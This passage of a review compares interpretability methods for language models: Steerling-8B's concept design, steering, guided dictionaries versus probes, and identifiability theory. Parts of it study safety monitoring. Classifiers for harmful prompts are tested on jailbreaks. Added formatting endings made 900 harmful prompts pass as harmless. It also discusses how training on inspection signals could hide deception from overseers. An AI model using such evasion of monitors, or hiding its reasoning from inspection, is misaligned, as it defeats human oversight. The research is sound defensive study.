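Even with these losses, the prediction error could push a labelled concept to carry extra information that helps predict text. Guide Labs limited this by replacing the model's own labelled part with the one implied by the Atlas labels. It did this every time at the start, half the time later in the main run, and never by the end of a shorter second run. In a smaller model, phasing out the replacement completely during the main run left benchmark scores unchanged, but the words each concept promoted matched its name less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead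 of 3.7.

### Performance and the share of each part

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% across seven benchmarks in the comparison by Madsen and colleagues. LLaMA2 7B scored 48.2%, DeepSeek 7B 49.3%, LLaMA3 8B 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B 67.3%, each trained with at least twice as much compute. Without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B would both be slightly ahead of Steerling-8B. The comparison doesn't include a model of the same size trained on the same text without concepts, so it doesn't show how much the concepts lower performance. Smaller models with and without concepts improved at broadly similar rates as compute increased, which suggests that the loss doesn't grow with scale.

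To measure how much of a prediction runs through the concepts, Guide Labs takes the absolute size of each part's contribution to a token's score:

concept share = (|labelled| + |discovered|) / (|labelled| + |discovered| + |leftover|)

The concept share averaged 87.6%, and the leftover made up the other 12.4%. This share combines the labelled and discovered parts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts that people named in advance. The discovered part could account for much of it, since it learns to capture everything the labels omit. The share is also calculated from absolute values, so it can be high even when the two parts mostly cancel out. If the labelled part adds 5, the discovered part subtracts 4 and the leftover adds 1, the concept share is 90%, but the leftover is half of the final score of 2.

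A more direct test is to remove the leftover from the trained model, which Guide Labs reports had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The release post reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting labelled concepts in new text. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. If Atlas supplied the test labels as well, the AUC measures how well the model reproduces Atlas's labels.

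According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, interpretability improves with scale. Over a 30-fold range of training compute, larger runs detected labelled concepts better, kept the labelled and discovered parts more separate, relied less on the leftover part, and had concept names that fitted better. Some of the improvement may come from larger activations, since the smallest models had to fit the same 33,732 labelled concepts into activations of only 320 numbers. Ismail and colleagues had earlier found that detection was about the same across model sizes. Longer training did not always help. In the last third of Steerling-8B's main run, the labelled and discovered parts became much more entangled, and the second run only partly reversed this.

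### Steering with a built-in direction

Guide Labs steers the model towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the activations at masked positions over a range of layers. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well written it was, both from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

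Nguyen did not compare steering with simply asking for the concept in the prompt. Madsen and colleagues did, on 72 concepts, using the model from the end of the main run:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main run, concept described in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main run, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
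| After second run, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. About a third of concepts didn't become active however strongly the team steered toward them, even though their directions were part of the model. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered steering during training. In the second run, they added short phases that rewarded the model for activating the injected concept and for using words characteristic of it. Steering improved, but its combined score only matched the one prompting had achieved before those phases. They don't report a prompting score for the final model.

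### Naming the discovered concepts

The discovered concepts have no names when training ends. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them by multiplying each concept's direction by the output weights and listing the tokens it promotes most. An obvious theme among these tokens becomes the concept's name. The examples include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. Many concern the form of text, which Atlas's tags for subject, purpose and tone would tend not to cover.

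Guide Labs compared the discovered concepts with the labelled ones. Discovered concepts mostly scored 0.20–0.30 on a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, and labelled ones 0.35–0.45. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp, at 7–8 out of 10, and about equally useful. The rating model was given only each concept's top tokens and assigned name, so its ratings are not evidence about the passages in which the concept is active. A concept for British spelling is easy to recognise from a list of words, but one for the step before a conclusion might not promote any distinctive words.

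The discovered directions also overlap heavily. To save memory, Guide Labs builds all 101,196 of them from combinations of 256 shared directions, so they span at most 256 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. With so many directions in so small a space, moving the activation along one must also move it along many others. This overlap counts against Madsen and colleagues' argument that the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned direction.

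### Training a model on its own explanation

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that a loss that matches concept strengths to labels could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Such training may make the signal look better without changing what the model does, and the signal is then no longer a useful check.

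The claim about causal effect is mostly wrong for this design. If the other parts stay fixed, halving a concept's strength halves its contribution to every token's score, so the result can be calculated in advance. There is also some evidence that the concepts' names fit. At the end of the main training run, before any loss had tied concepts to particular words, Steerling-8B's labelled concepts scored 3.73 out of 5 for promoting words that match their names.

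However, all of this concerns only the last step of the computation. The concept strengths are computed from x, which is itself the output of 32 layers. If someone asks the model whether a patient needs emergency care, the earlier layers might compute the answer "no" through steps that don't correspond to any label. The breakdown would then list the concepts whose directions raise the score for "no". That list would describe the final sum accurately, but it could leave out everything that led to the answer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend to every part of the model. They also point out that a concept called "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, in which case its contribution would still be exact, but its name wouldn't fully describe it.

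The labels are a further reason for doubt, because Atlas labels what a passage contains, not why a model wrote it. A deliberate falsehood about baking could receive the same labels as an honest mistake. The printed concept loss makes this worse, because if the model represented deception while processing a passage that Atlas had not labelled as deceptive, training would push it to lower that concept's strength. The information could then move into the discovered concepts or the leftover, which is essentially the concern raised in the LessWrong post.

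### An independent test in medical triage

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes correcting harmful outputs by finding and suppressing the concepts that contributed to them. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested whether changing concepts could correct mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent attention. For each case, they chose the 20 labelled concepts whose strengths best separated recognised from missed hazards of the same kind, and set those strengths to new values.

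Among 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor, the model missed 85 and recognised 47. The best setting of the chosen concepts corrected 17 of the misses but caused the model to miss 25 hazards it had recognised. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference between chosen and random concepts was not statistically significant. The best setting for the chosen concepts was also zero, which is odd if they represented the hazard.

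This is a poor result for concept editing, but the test was hard for Steerling-8B. Across all 400 cases, the unmodified model flagged 35% of the hazards and 31% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. It may have had little medical judgement for any edit to bring out. It was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The doctor's cases covered 18 kinds of hazard, with about seven cases each, which is very little data for choosing 20 concepts out of 33,732. Basu and colleagues describe all of these concepts as medical, but only about 8% of Atlas concepts are. They also replaced concept strengths directly, whereas the steering that Guide Labs trained and scored adds directions in earlier layers. A fairer test would use a task the model can already do reasonably well and choose the concepts by name.

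## Guided dictionaries compared with probes and fully labelled dictionaries

Guide Labs needed labels for billions of passages to train Steerling-8B, and AlignSAE needed a labelled dataset even for six relations. Anyone with labelled examples can also train a probe, or subtract one average activation from another, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. Both methods take far less compute than training a dictionary.

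A dictionary also starts at a disadvantage to a probe, because the latents leave out some of the information in the activation. Each latent's strength is a linear function of the activation with a cut-off, so a probe can already use any direction that a single latent uses. Researchers hoped dictionaries would make up for this when labels are scarce or the test text differs from the training text, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

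### Computing every direction from labels

In a fully labelled dictionary, researchers compute every direction from labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one to evaluate unlabelled dictionaries against. They chose a task that earlier research had explained in detail, in which GPT-2 small is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". The parts of the network that do this use three properties of the sentence: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

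For each value of each property, the team computed a direction from averages:

u(property = value) = mean of x over prompts with that value − mean of x over all prompts

The dictionary then approximates any activation on the task with three directions:

x̂ = mean of x + u(recipient = Mary) + u(repeated = John) + u(order = recipient first)

Makelov and colleagues subtracted the direction for the old order and added the one for the new order, to make the model process the sentence as if the order were reversed. Simple averages work here because the three properties vary independently. If Mary were usually the recipient in sentences where the recipient comes first, the direction for Mary would also contain part of the direction for that order. They recommend fitting all the directions together by linear regression in such cases.

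With the labelled dictionary, swapping a single direction produced the same next token as replacing the whole activation with one from the altered sentence in more than 80% of cases, for every property and part of the network tested. Unlabelled dictionaries trained on the same parts of GPT-2 reconstructed the activations less well, and those trained on general web text did worse than those trained on sentences from the task. With the task dictionaries, changing two to six latents could alter the order and, to a small extent, the recipient. The general dictionaries often required changing 32 or more, which sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction.

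For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the task sentences but kept their directions at random starting values. The general dictionaries gave only about as much control as these did. Narrowing the training text therefore improved control, but averages computed from labels worked better still. The team did little tuning of the unlabelled dictionaries, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

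They also found that narrow text may not be enough, because a dictionary can learn a slightly stronger concept instead of an equally common one. In one part of the network, the recipient's name and the repeated name both affect the answer, and both occur in every sentence. Yet the task dictionaries learned latents for many individual recipients and few for repeated names. The recipient directions were slightly longer, so capturing them removed more error. When the team subtracted part of the recipient directions from the activations, the dictionaries learned more of the repeated names.

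This kind of benchmark requires knowing which properties matter. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of properties crucial, and they could make that choice only because others had already worked out how GPT-2 does the task.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

A larger comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), does not require the directions to add up to the activation. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of what Gemma Scope latents supposedly represent. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them responses that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept. An example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the labels for one concept cost less than a cent.

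The team also introduced a supervised method of their own, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction w for each concept and uses it for both detection and steering. Its detection score for a token's activation x is

f(x) = ReLU(x · w)

During training, they average the k highest detection scores in the passage, call the result m, and add the direction to every token's activation:

x′ = x + m w

They then adjust w so that the model, running on the changed activations, gives a higher probability to responses that contain the concept. A penalty reduces the detection scores outside the top k. SCAR and G-SAE, by contrast, don't use the labels to train the steering direction directly.

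To score steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
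| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Choosing the latent using the labels instead of its description raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the dictionary's deficit therefore came from poor descriptions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published ones tend to describe particular tokens and miss abstract ideas. But a classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma's activations, scored 0.914. Much of the generated text must have been easy to classify by vocabulary, so the test is weak at distinguishing between good detectors.

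The methods differed more clearly in steering. The probe was among the best at detection but one of the worst at steering, and using labels to choose a latent did not improve steering. AlignSAE, when trained without its decorrelation loss, was also better at detection than at control. ReFT-r1 was much better at steering, probably because its training included the effect on the model's output, but prompting still beat it by a wide margin on the 9B model.

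Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar disadvantage for latents in controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes in. A difference in means scored 84.5 when computed from activations and 42.3 when computed from latents. The two versions used different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

Wu and colleagues also released ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions for about 16,000 concepts, a labelled dictionary as large as some unlabelled ones. Adding a concept does not require retraining the rest. However, each direction is learned from its own small dataset, so there is no reconstruction error with which to measure how much of an activation the 16,000 concepts leave out.

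AxBench tested only Gemma Scope's general dictionaries and no guided ones such as SCAR or G-SAE. The nearest comparison is in the G-SAE paper, where G-SAE clearly beat the difference-in-means method on two of four steering tasks.

### Choosing better latents

If bad descriptions were the main problem, better ones should improve steering as well as detection. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) tested this by using labelled data to name Gemma Scope's latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a latent was active, predicted the tag if that share passed a threshold, and compared the predictions with the real tags.

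Their score was a version of F1 calculated as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, so false positives lower it sharply. This favours latents that are active through much of a post over those that activate on a passing mention. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and took the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each forum.

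Steering the chat version of Gemma-2-9B with these latents worked far better than expected from AxBench's results. On several forums, the scores were about level with AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. In AxBench's own tests on that model, LoRA averaged about 0.59, general latents 0.17 and prompting 1.07. Prompting remained ahead in the new tests, and its scores also rose, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to write about than many of AxBench's descriptions.

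AxBench, however, assigned the concepts and tested each method on them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the latents that best matched a tag. Their selected latents steered better than random ones even under the old descriptions, so part of the gain came from the selection. This is good evidence that some latents in a general dictionary have the effects their names suggest, but these results don't help someone whose concept has no latent. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that their 50-post minimum helped by removing topics the dictionary had not learned.

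### Detecting harmful prompts

Two experiments compared guided dictionaries with simple classifiers on a safety-relevant task. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. Some classifiers used dictionary latents as input, and others used raw activations. All were trained on synthetic prompts, then tested on other synthetic sets and one set written by people. For some of the dictionaries, the researchers added extra synthetic biology text to the training data.

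On the synthetic sets, the classifiers worked best when their input was each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, and latents then matched or slightly beat raw activations. With a dictionary of a million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better than latents on the human-written set. The extra biology text improved the latents' results on every set except the human-written one. The added text, the classifiers' training prompts and the other test sets were all synthetic, so the dictionary may have learned something about the style of synthetic text as well as about biology.

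The guided dictionary had its best result on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as strings of characters. A classifier on the latents of a dictionary trained on a 90% biology mixture reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a classifier on raw activations. Researchers had hoped for this kind of advantage when test text differs from training text. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless call raw activations a strong baseline and present the work as preliminary.

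In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a clearer result in the other direction. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, using 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from different sources for testing. Both sets contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, but the test set used new ones. Both sets also contained harmless requests that included harmful text, such as a request to put a harmful passage in capital letters.

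A linear probe on the activations had an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar set. The best single latent from the original Gemma Scope dictionaries was much worse. Those dictionaries had been trained on the chat model's activations from web text, so the team fine-tuned them on conversations that included the model's own replies. This closed only about half the gap to the probe.

Combining latents helped more. Classifiers that used five or more latents came close to the probe, and those that used about 20 fitted the training data almost perfectly. But on new jailbreaks the classifiers lost more accuracy than the probe did, the opposite of what the team had expected.

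Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the dictionaries' reconstructions to test whether they preserved information about harmful intent. On the unfamiliar set, these probes scored 0.048 below a probe on the original activations. Fine-tuning on conversations narrowed this gap by about a fifth, to 0.039. It had a larger effect on single latents, which suggests that it mostly concentrated the information in fewer latents, much as chat text did with refusal in the Qwen experiment.

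More guidance did not improve the dictionaries. Training from scratch on conversations worked about as well as fine-tuning, and neither adding the probe's training prompts to the dictionary's text nor resetting some latents to free them for new concepts made a significant difference. The probe was already almost perfect, so the test could not have shown a dictionary doing much better. Even so, for this task, someone with a few thousand labelled prompts should train a probe.

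### A stronger baseline

Both teams used one task, so for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 classification datasets. The tasks range from predicting whether a headline made the front page to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma Scope's general dictionaries and trained classifiers on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the activations.

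With many dictionaries and settings to try, some version would beat the ordinary methods on a given dataset by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best score on validation data, as a researcher would, and then measured its score on separate test data. They compared the test scores with and without latents among the options. With plenty of balanced data, latents had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data.

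Validation scores would be misleading when labels are wrong or test text is unfamiliar, so in these settings the team compared latents directly with logistic regression. Latents again did no better. Even a readable latent may not generalise. For example, a latent for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing it with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Bricken and colleagues had found latents more robust to translation, but they used a different model, a biology-heavy dictionary and classifiers that could combine many latents.

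Kantamneni and colleagues also question the raw-activation baseline in the Anthropic note. Taking a latent's highest value over a prompt makes sense if the latent represents something specific. Bricken and colleagues did the same with each number in the raw activation, where the highest values may come from different tokens and the resulting vector need not resemble any real activation. A better baseline learns which tokens to use:

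score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, the learned vector q sets each token's weight, and v is the direction that detects the concept. Suppose only two tokens matter, with xₜ · q equal to 2 and 0. Their weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the first contributes most of the score.

Latents outperformed probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the latents used the whole prompt, but fell to 8.7% when the probes did too. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from giving the latents information that the probes lacked. Nobody seems to have run the improved probe on Anthropic's translated prompts, so it is unclear whether the biology dictionary would still outperform it there.

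### Misleading data

All three teams found problems in their datasets by reading latents. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier treated a latent for academic formatting instructions as a sign that a prompt was harmless. They took 300 harmful prompts and added each of three endings that requested things like an abstract or a word count. Almost all of the 900 altered prompts then passed as harmless, and the raw-activation classifier misclassified them too. Smith and colleagues found that a latent for question marks separated their two classes well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before comparing methods, so the probe's excellent score is partly due to the dictionary.

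A probe can reveal the same kind of flaw. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for punctuation distinguished the two, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it, too, was most active on punctuation. Bricken and colleagues had found raw activations much less useful for designing misleading prompts, but they had looked at single numbers in the activation rather than the probe's whole direction.

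Latents are still convenient for this work because they can separate patterns that a probe would combine into one direction, and researchers can look up existing descriptions of many of them. A latent can also be less affected by bad labels. In a standard grammar dataset, a vote among three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those examples, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a probe trained on the original labels did.

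Marks, a co-author of the biography-classifier experiment, argues that these comparisons test whether a classifier is more robust when it relies on fewer concepts, not how well a dictionary decomposes activations. Even if a dictionary split activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier limited to a few of its latents might generalise no better than a probe, and the same could be true of any interpretability method. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the large gap still counts against dictionaries, because it means they failed to isolate a concept people care about. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the dictionaries are at fault or the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

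Marks considers it fairer to let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by removing those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar by having a language model rank eight latents by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but these gains were far smaller than the drop caused by the change of text. A third task seemed to need all eight latents. The biography classifier remains the better example of a case where the necessary labels are missing, though Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well there. Another commenter doubted that cases with missing labels would be common, since researchers could put the same effort into collecting the labels.

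### How much of a labelled list does a dictionary cover?

Labels can also serve to measure a dictionary without turning it into a classifier. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, asked how well unlabelled dictionaries for image models cover a list of human concepts. They first trained a concept bottleneck model, which predicts labelled concepts from an activation and then classifies the image from those predictions. This gives a direction v for every concept on the list. They then tried to build each one from the dictionary's directions dⱼ, using only positive amounts αⱼ, by minimising

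‖v − Σⱼ αⱼ dⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ αⱼ

The dictionary's "concept cone" is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding its directions in positive amounts. Coverage is the total squared length of the labelled concepts' directions as rebuilt from the dictionary, divided by the total squared length of the original directions. A score near 1 means the cone contains most of the labelled concepts. A second measure is the share of variance in the labelled concepts' strengths that a linear prediction from the latents can explain.

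For one image model, ResNet-50, they compared trained dictionaries with random ones on a large set of general photographs (ImageNet) and a set of bird photographs (CUB):

| Images | Dictionary | Coverage | Variance in concept strengths explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| CUB | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| CUB | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 |

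The random dictionaries had much higher coverage, probably because random directions spread out evenly and their sums can reach almost any target. Predicting concept strengths is a better test, but on the bird photographs even random latents explained 85% of the variance. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that no single score is enough. Letting more latents be active at once improved both coverage and prediction, but individual latents then matched individual concepts less closely.

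They did not test language models. They regard the labelled concepts as a partial reference that reflects what the annotators chose to include. One of their scores takes each latent's correlation with the most similar labelled direction and averages these over the whole dictionary, so a latent for a real but unlabelled pattern would usually lower the score.

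## Whether a guided dictionary can still find the unexpected

Probes take less compute to train than dictionaries and often detect known concepts better, so the main reason to train a dictionary is to find patterns that nobody has labelled. Guidance may make a dictionary worse at this, because researchers partly decide what it will contain when they choose its text or labels.

### What counts as a surprise

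A latent counts as a surprise here if it predicts or changes the model's behaviour and nobody specified it through the labels or the choice of text. To apply this definition fairly, researchers have to write down before training which concepts they have labelled and which they expect the text to add, because almost any latent can seem expected in hindsight. They also have to measure the latent's effect on prompts they did not use to find it. In a medical dictionary, a latent for drug doses would be expected, but a latent for exam questions with a misleading first sentence would be a surprise if removing it changed the model's diagnoses.

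*Position* calls a concept unknown if the researcher can't name it beforehand as the answer to the question at hand, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, Smith and colleagues learned from a latent that question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones.

The definition has to include the effect on behaviour because a clear description is weak evidence. Even the latents of Korznikov's near-random dictionaries were easy to describe.

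### What guidance can hide

A dictionary can't learn a latent for something that never occurs in its training text. An investigator who searches only the narrow text also won't find examples to help interpret a latent that is never active there. For example, a dictionary trained on chemistry papers is unlikely to reveal that a model flatters its users.

Changing the training text can change most of a dictionary. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a LessWrong post, trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small and counted how many latents in one had a close match in another. Two dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values, matched on about 55% of latents. Two trained on different broad text collections, the Pile and RedPajama, matched on 29%. Two trained on RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic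 stories, matched on 6%. These results come from one small model, and a latent without a close match doesn't prove that the other dictionary lacks the concept.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found more overlap. They embedded whole texts with two models and trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary matched one in another with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The median match rate was 1% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Latents that were common in both collections were the most likely to match. A dictionary trained on narrow text therefore probably keeps many of the patterns that are common everywhere, and the patterns it loses are those that are rare or absent in the chosen field.

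Reserved latents create a different problem, because the labels determine in advance how finely the dictionary divides a concept. A single latent for toxicity covers insults, threats and slurs. If a model responds to threats in an unusual way, that latent can't show the difference, because it is active on all three.

A free latent could still learn to detect threats, but AlignSAE's decorrelation loss discourages it from doing so. Suppose 10% of passages are toxic, 2% contain threats, and every threat is toxic. If both latents are simply on or off, their covariance is

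0.02 − (0.10 × 0.02) = 0.018

An unrelated free latent would have zero covariance, so the loss penalises the threat latent for subdividing a labelled concept. G-SAE has no such loss, and its toxicity dictionary contained a free latent for a particular swear word.

Dictionaries trained without labels can hold several levels of detail. In one with 131,072 latents, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent was broad and the other narrower, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. The level of detail still depends on training settings. As their dictionaries grew, the match for the prefix "a" got worse, then improved in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents per text as the largest, so a tight sparsity limit may have caused it. An investigator can vary such settings and look at the results, whereas a reserved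 latent stays at the level its label describes.

The free latents can still reveal unexpected concepts, but only ones that the labels don't cover. In Steerling-8B, for example, the discovered concepts often concerned spelling, typing errors and other matters of form that the labels rarely covered. Some free latents may also be fragments of a labelled concept. Researchers could check for this by predicting the behaviour from the reserved latents alone, then seeing whether adding the free latent improves the prediction. Model diffing misses flaws that both models share, because they don't appear as differences.

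### What narrow text can bring out

Narrow text can also reveal latents that a general dictionary is too coarse to hold. Peng and colleagues give a mathematical reason. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few concept directions from a very long list. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain concept i, and rank the concepts from most to least common. For a dictionary with m latents, the tail is the total frequency of all the concepts ranked below m:

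T(m) = p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + p₍ₘ₊₂₎ + …

They prove that a well-trained dictionary recovers concept i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary or the length of the list.

Specialist text can change both sides of this inequality. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a symptom appears in 0.01% of general texts and that the average text contains two concepts from the tail, so T(m) is 2. The ratio of pᵢ to T(m) is then 1 to 20,000. In medical text, the symptom might appear in 2% of passages, and T(m) might fall to 0.1 because most other subjects rarely come up. The ratio is then 1 to 5, so the symptom is far more likely to meet the condition with the same number of latents.

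The guarantee is weak for large dictionaries. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i², the number of concepts that the theorem guarantees will be recovered grows only with the square root of m, the number of latents. A dictionary with a hundred times as many latents is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many concepts. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

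The proof also assumes that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. Korznikov's experiments with artificial data suggest that this may be too optimistic, because none of the dictionaries came close to the nearly perfect solution that should have existed.

Bricken and colleagues added biology text to get latents for one dangerous subject, so the finer latent they gained was expected. Surprises would have to come from other latents that the added text produced, such as one for a style of question that makes the model less careful.

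Leaving a subject out of the training text may also do less damage than one would expect. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes image dictionaries trained without any pictures of tench, a kind of fish. The average quality of concept recovery hardly changed when tench pictures were added back for testing and used to select latents, possibly because latents learned from other pictures combined to detect the fish. But the average covers all the classes in the dataset, which dilutes any loss on tench. The paper suggests using such losses to find new concepts, because if the latents capture one concept badly and all the others well, that concept may be new to the dictionary.

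### What a method can find without labels

Older research on images gives a general reason to doubt that a dictionary will find the "right" concepts without help. Disentanglement means separating the independent factors behind data, such as the shape, colour and position of an object in an image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data.

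The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each following a standard normal distribution. Mix them as follows:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The mixtures u and v are also independent, and each is standard normal. No method can determine from the data alone whether z₁ and z₂ or u and v are the original factors. The proof covers any two or more independent continuous factors. They can always be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on all the old ones while the data look the same.

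Sparse dictionaries avoid this problem by assuming that z₁ and z₂ are usually zero and rarely active together. If that holds, most data points lie on one of two lines. Describing such a point takes one number in terms of z₁ and z₂ but two in terms of u and v, so optimizing for sparsity selects the original factors.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, describe when this preference guarantees a unique answer. They treat concepts as hidden variables and ask which restrictions on the concepts, and on how they combine into activations, leave only one explanation of the data. One of their results assumes that each activation is a weighted sum of at most s concepts, that the data cover every combination of s concepts, and that any 2s concept directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. With unlimited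 data, the concepts are then unique apart from their order and scale.

Without the last condition, the same activation can have more than one explanation. Suppose there are directions for "tree" and "sidewalk", and a third that is exactly their sum. An activation equal to that sum could mean that both concepts are present or that only the third one is. The standard formulation of a sparse autoencoder doesn't rule out such cases, and Squires and Ravikumar note that it lacks the guarantee. Labels can resolve the ambiguity for the concepts they cover, but the free latents still depend on sparsity and on the data.

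Experiments on images suggest that labels matter. In 2018, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to tell without labels which models had separated the factors of variation well. The models were variational autoencoders with ten latents, not sparse dictionaries, so the results may not carry over.

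A follow-up, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019), found more encouraging results with only 100 or 1,000 labelled images. It tested two approaches, one using the labels to choose among models trained without them and the other adding a loss much like SCAR's during training. With 100 fully labelled images, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each dataset, training on the labels gave the best result in 70.5% of trials. Both approaches still worked when labels were coarse or partly random.

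The most relevant trials used labels for only two factors, chosen at random. The labels for a guided dictionary are always incomplete too, since nobody can label every concept in a language model. With 100 labelled images, training on the two factors was no better than using the labels to choose a model. With 1,000, it did better in 62.6% of trials. But the scores combine labelled and unlabelled factors, so we can't tell from them whether the labelled ones improved at the expense of the rest. The team says it isn't clear how to adapt the scores to measure the separation of only some factors.

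### Why novelty needs a baseline

Suppose a team trains a dictionary on specialist text and finds that 70% of its latents have no match in a general dictionary. These latents may not represent new concepts, because changing only the random seed can produce the same figure. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations with different seeds. In Llama-3-8B, with about 131,000 latents in each dictionary, only 30% of latents had a match in the other dictionary. Two latents counted as a match only if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

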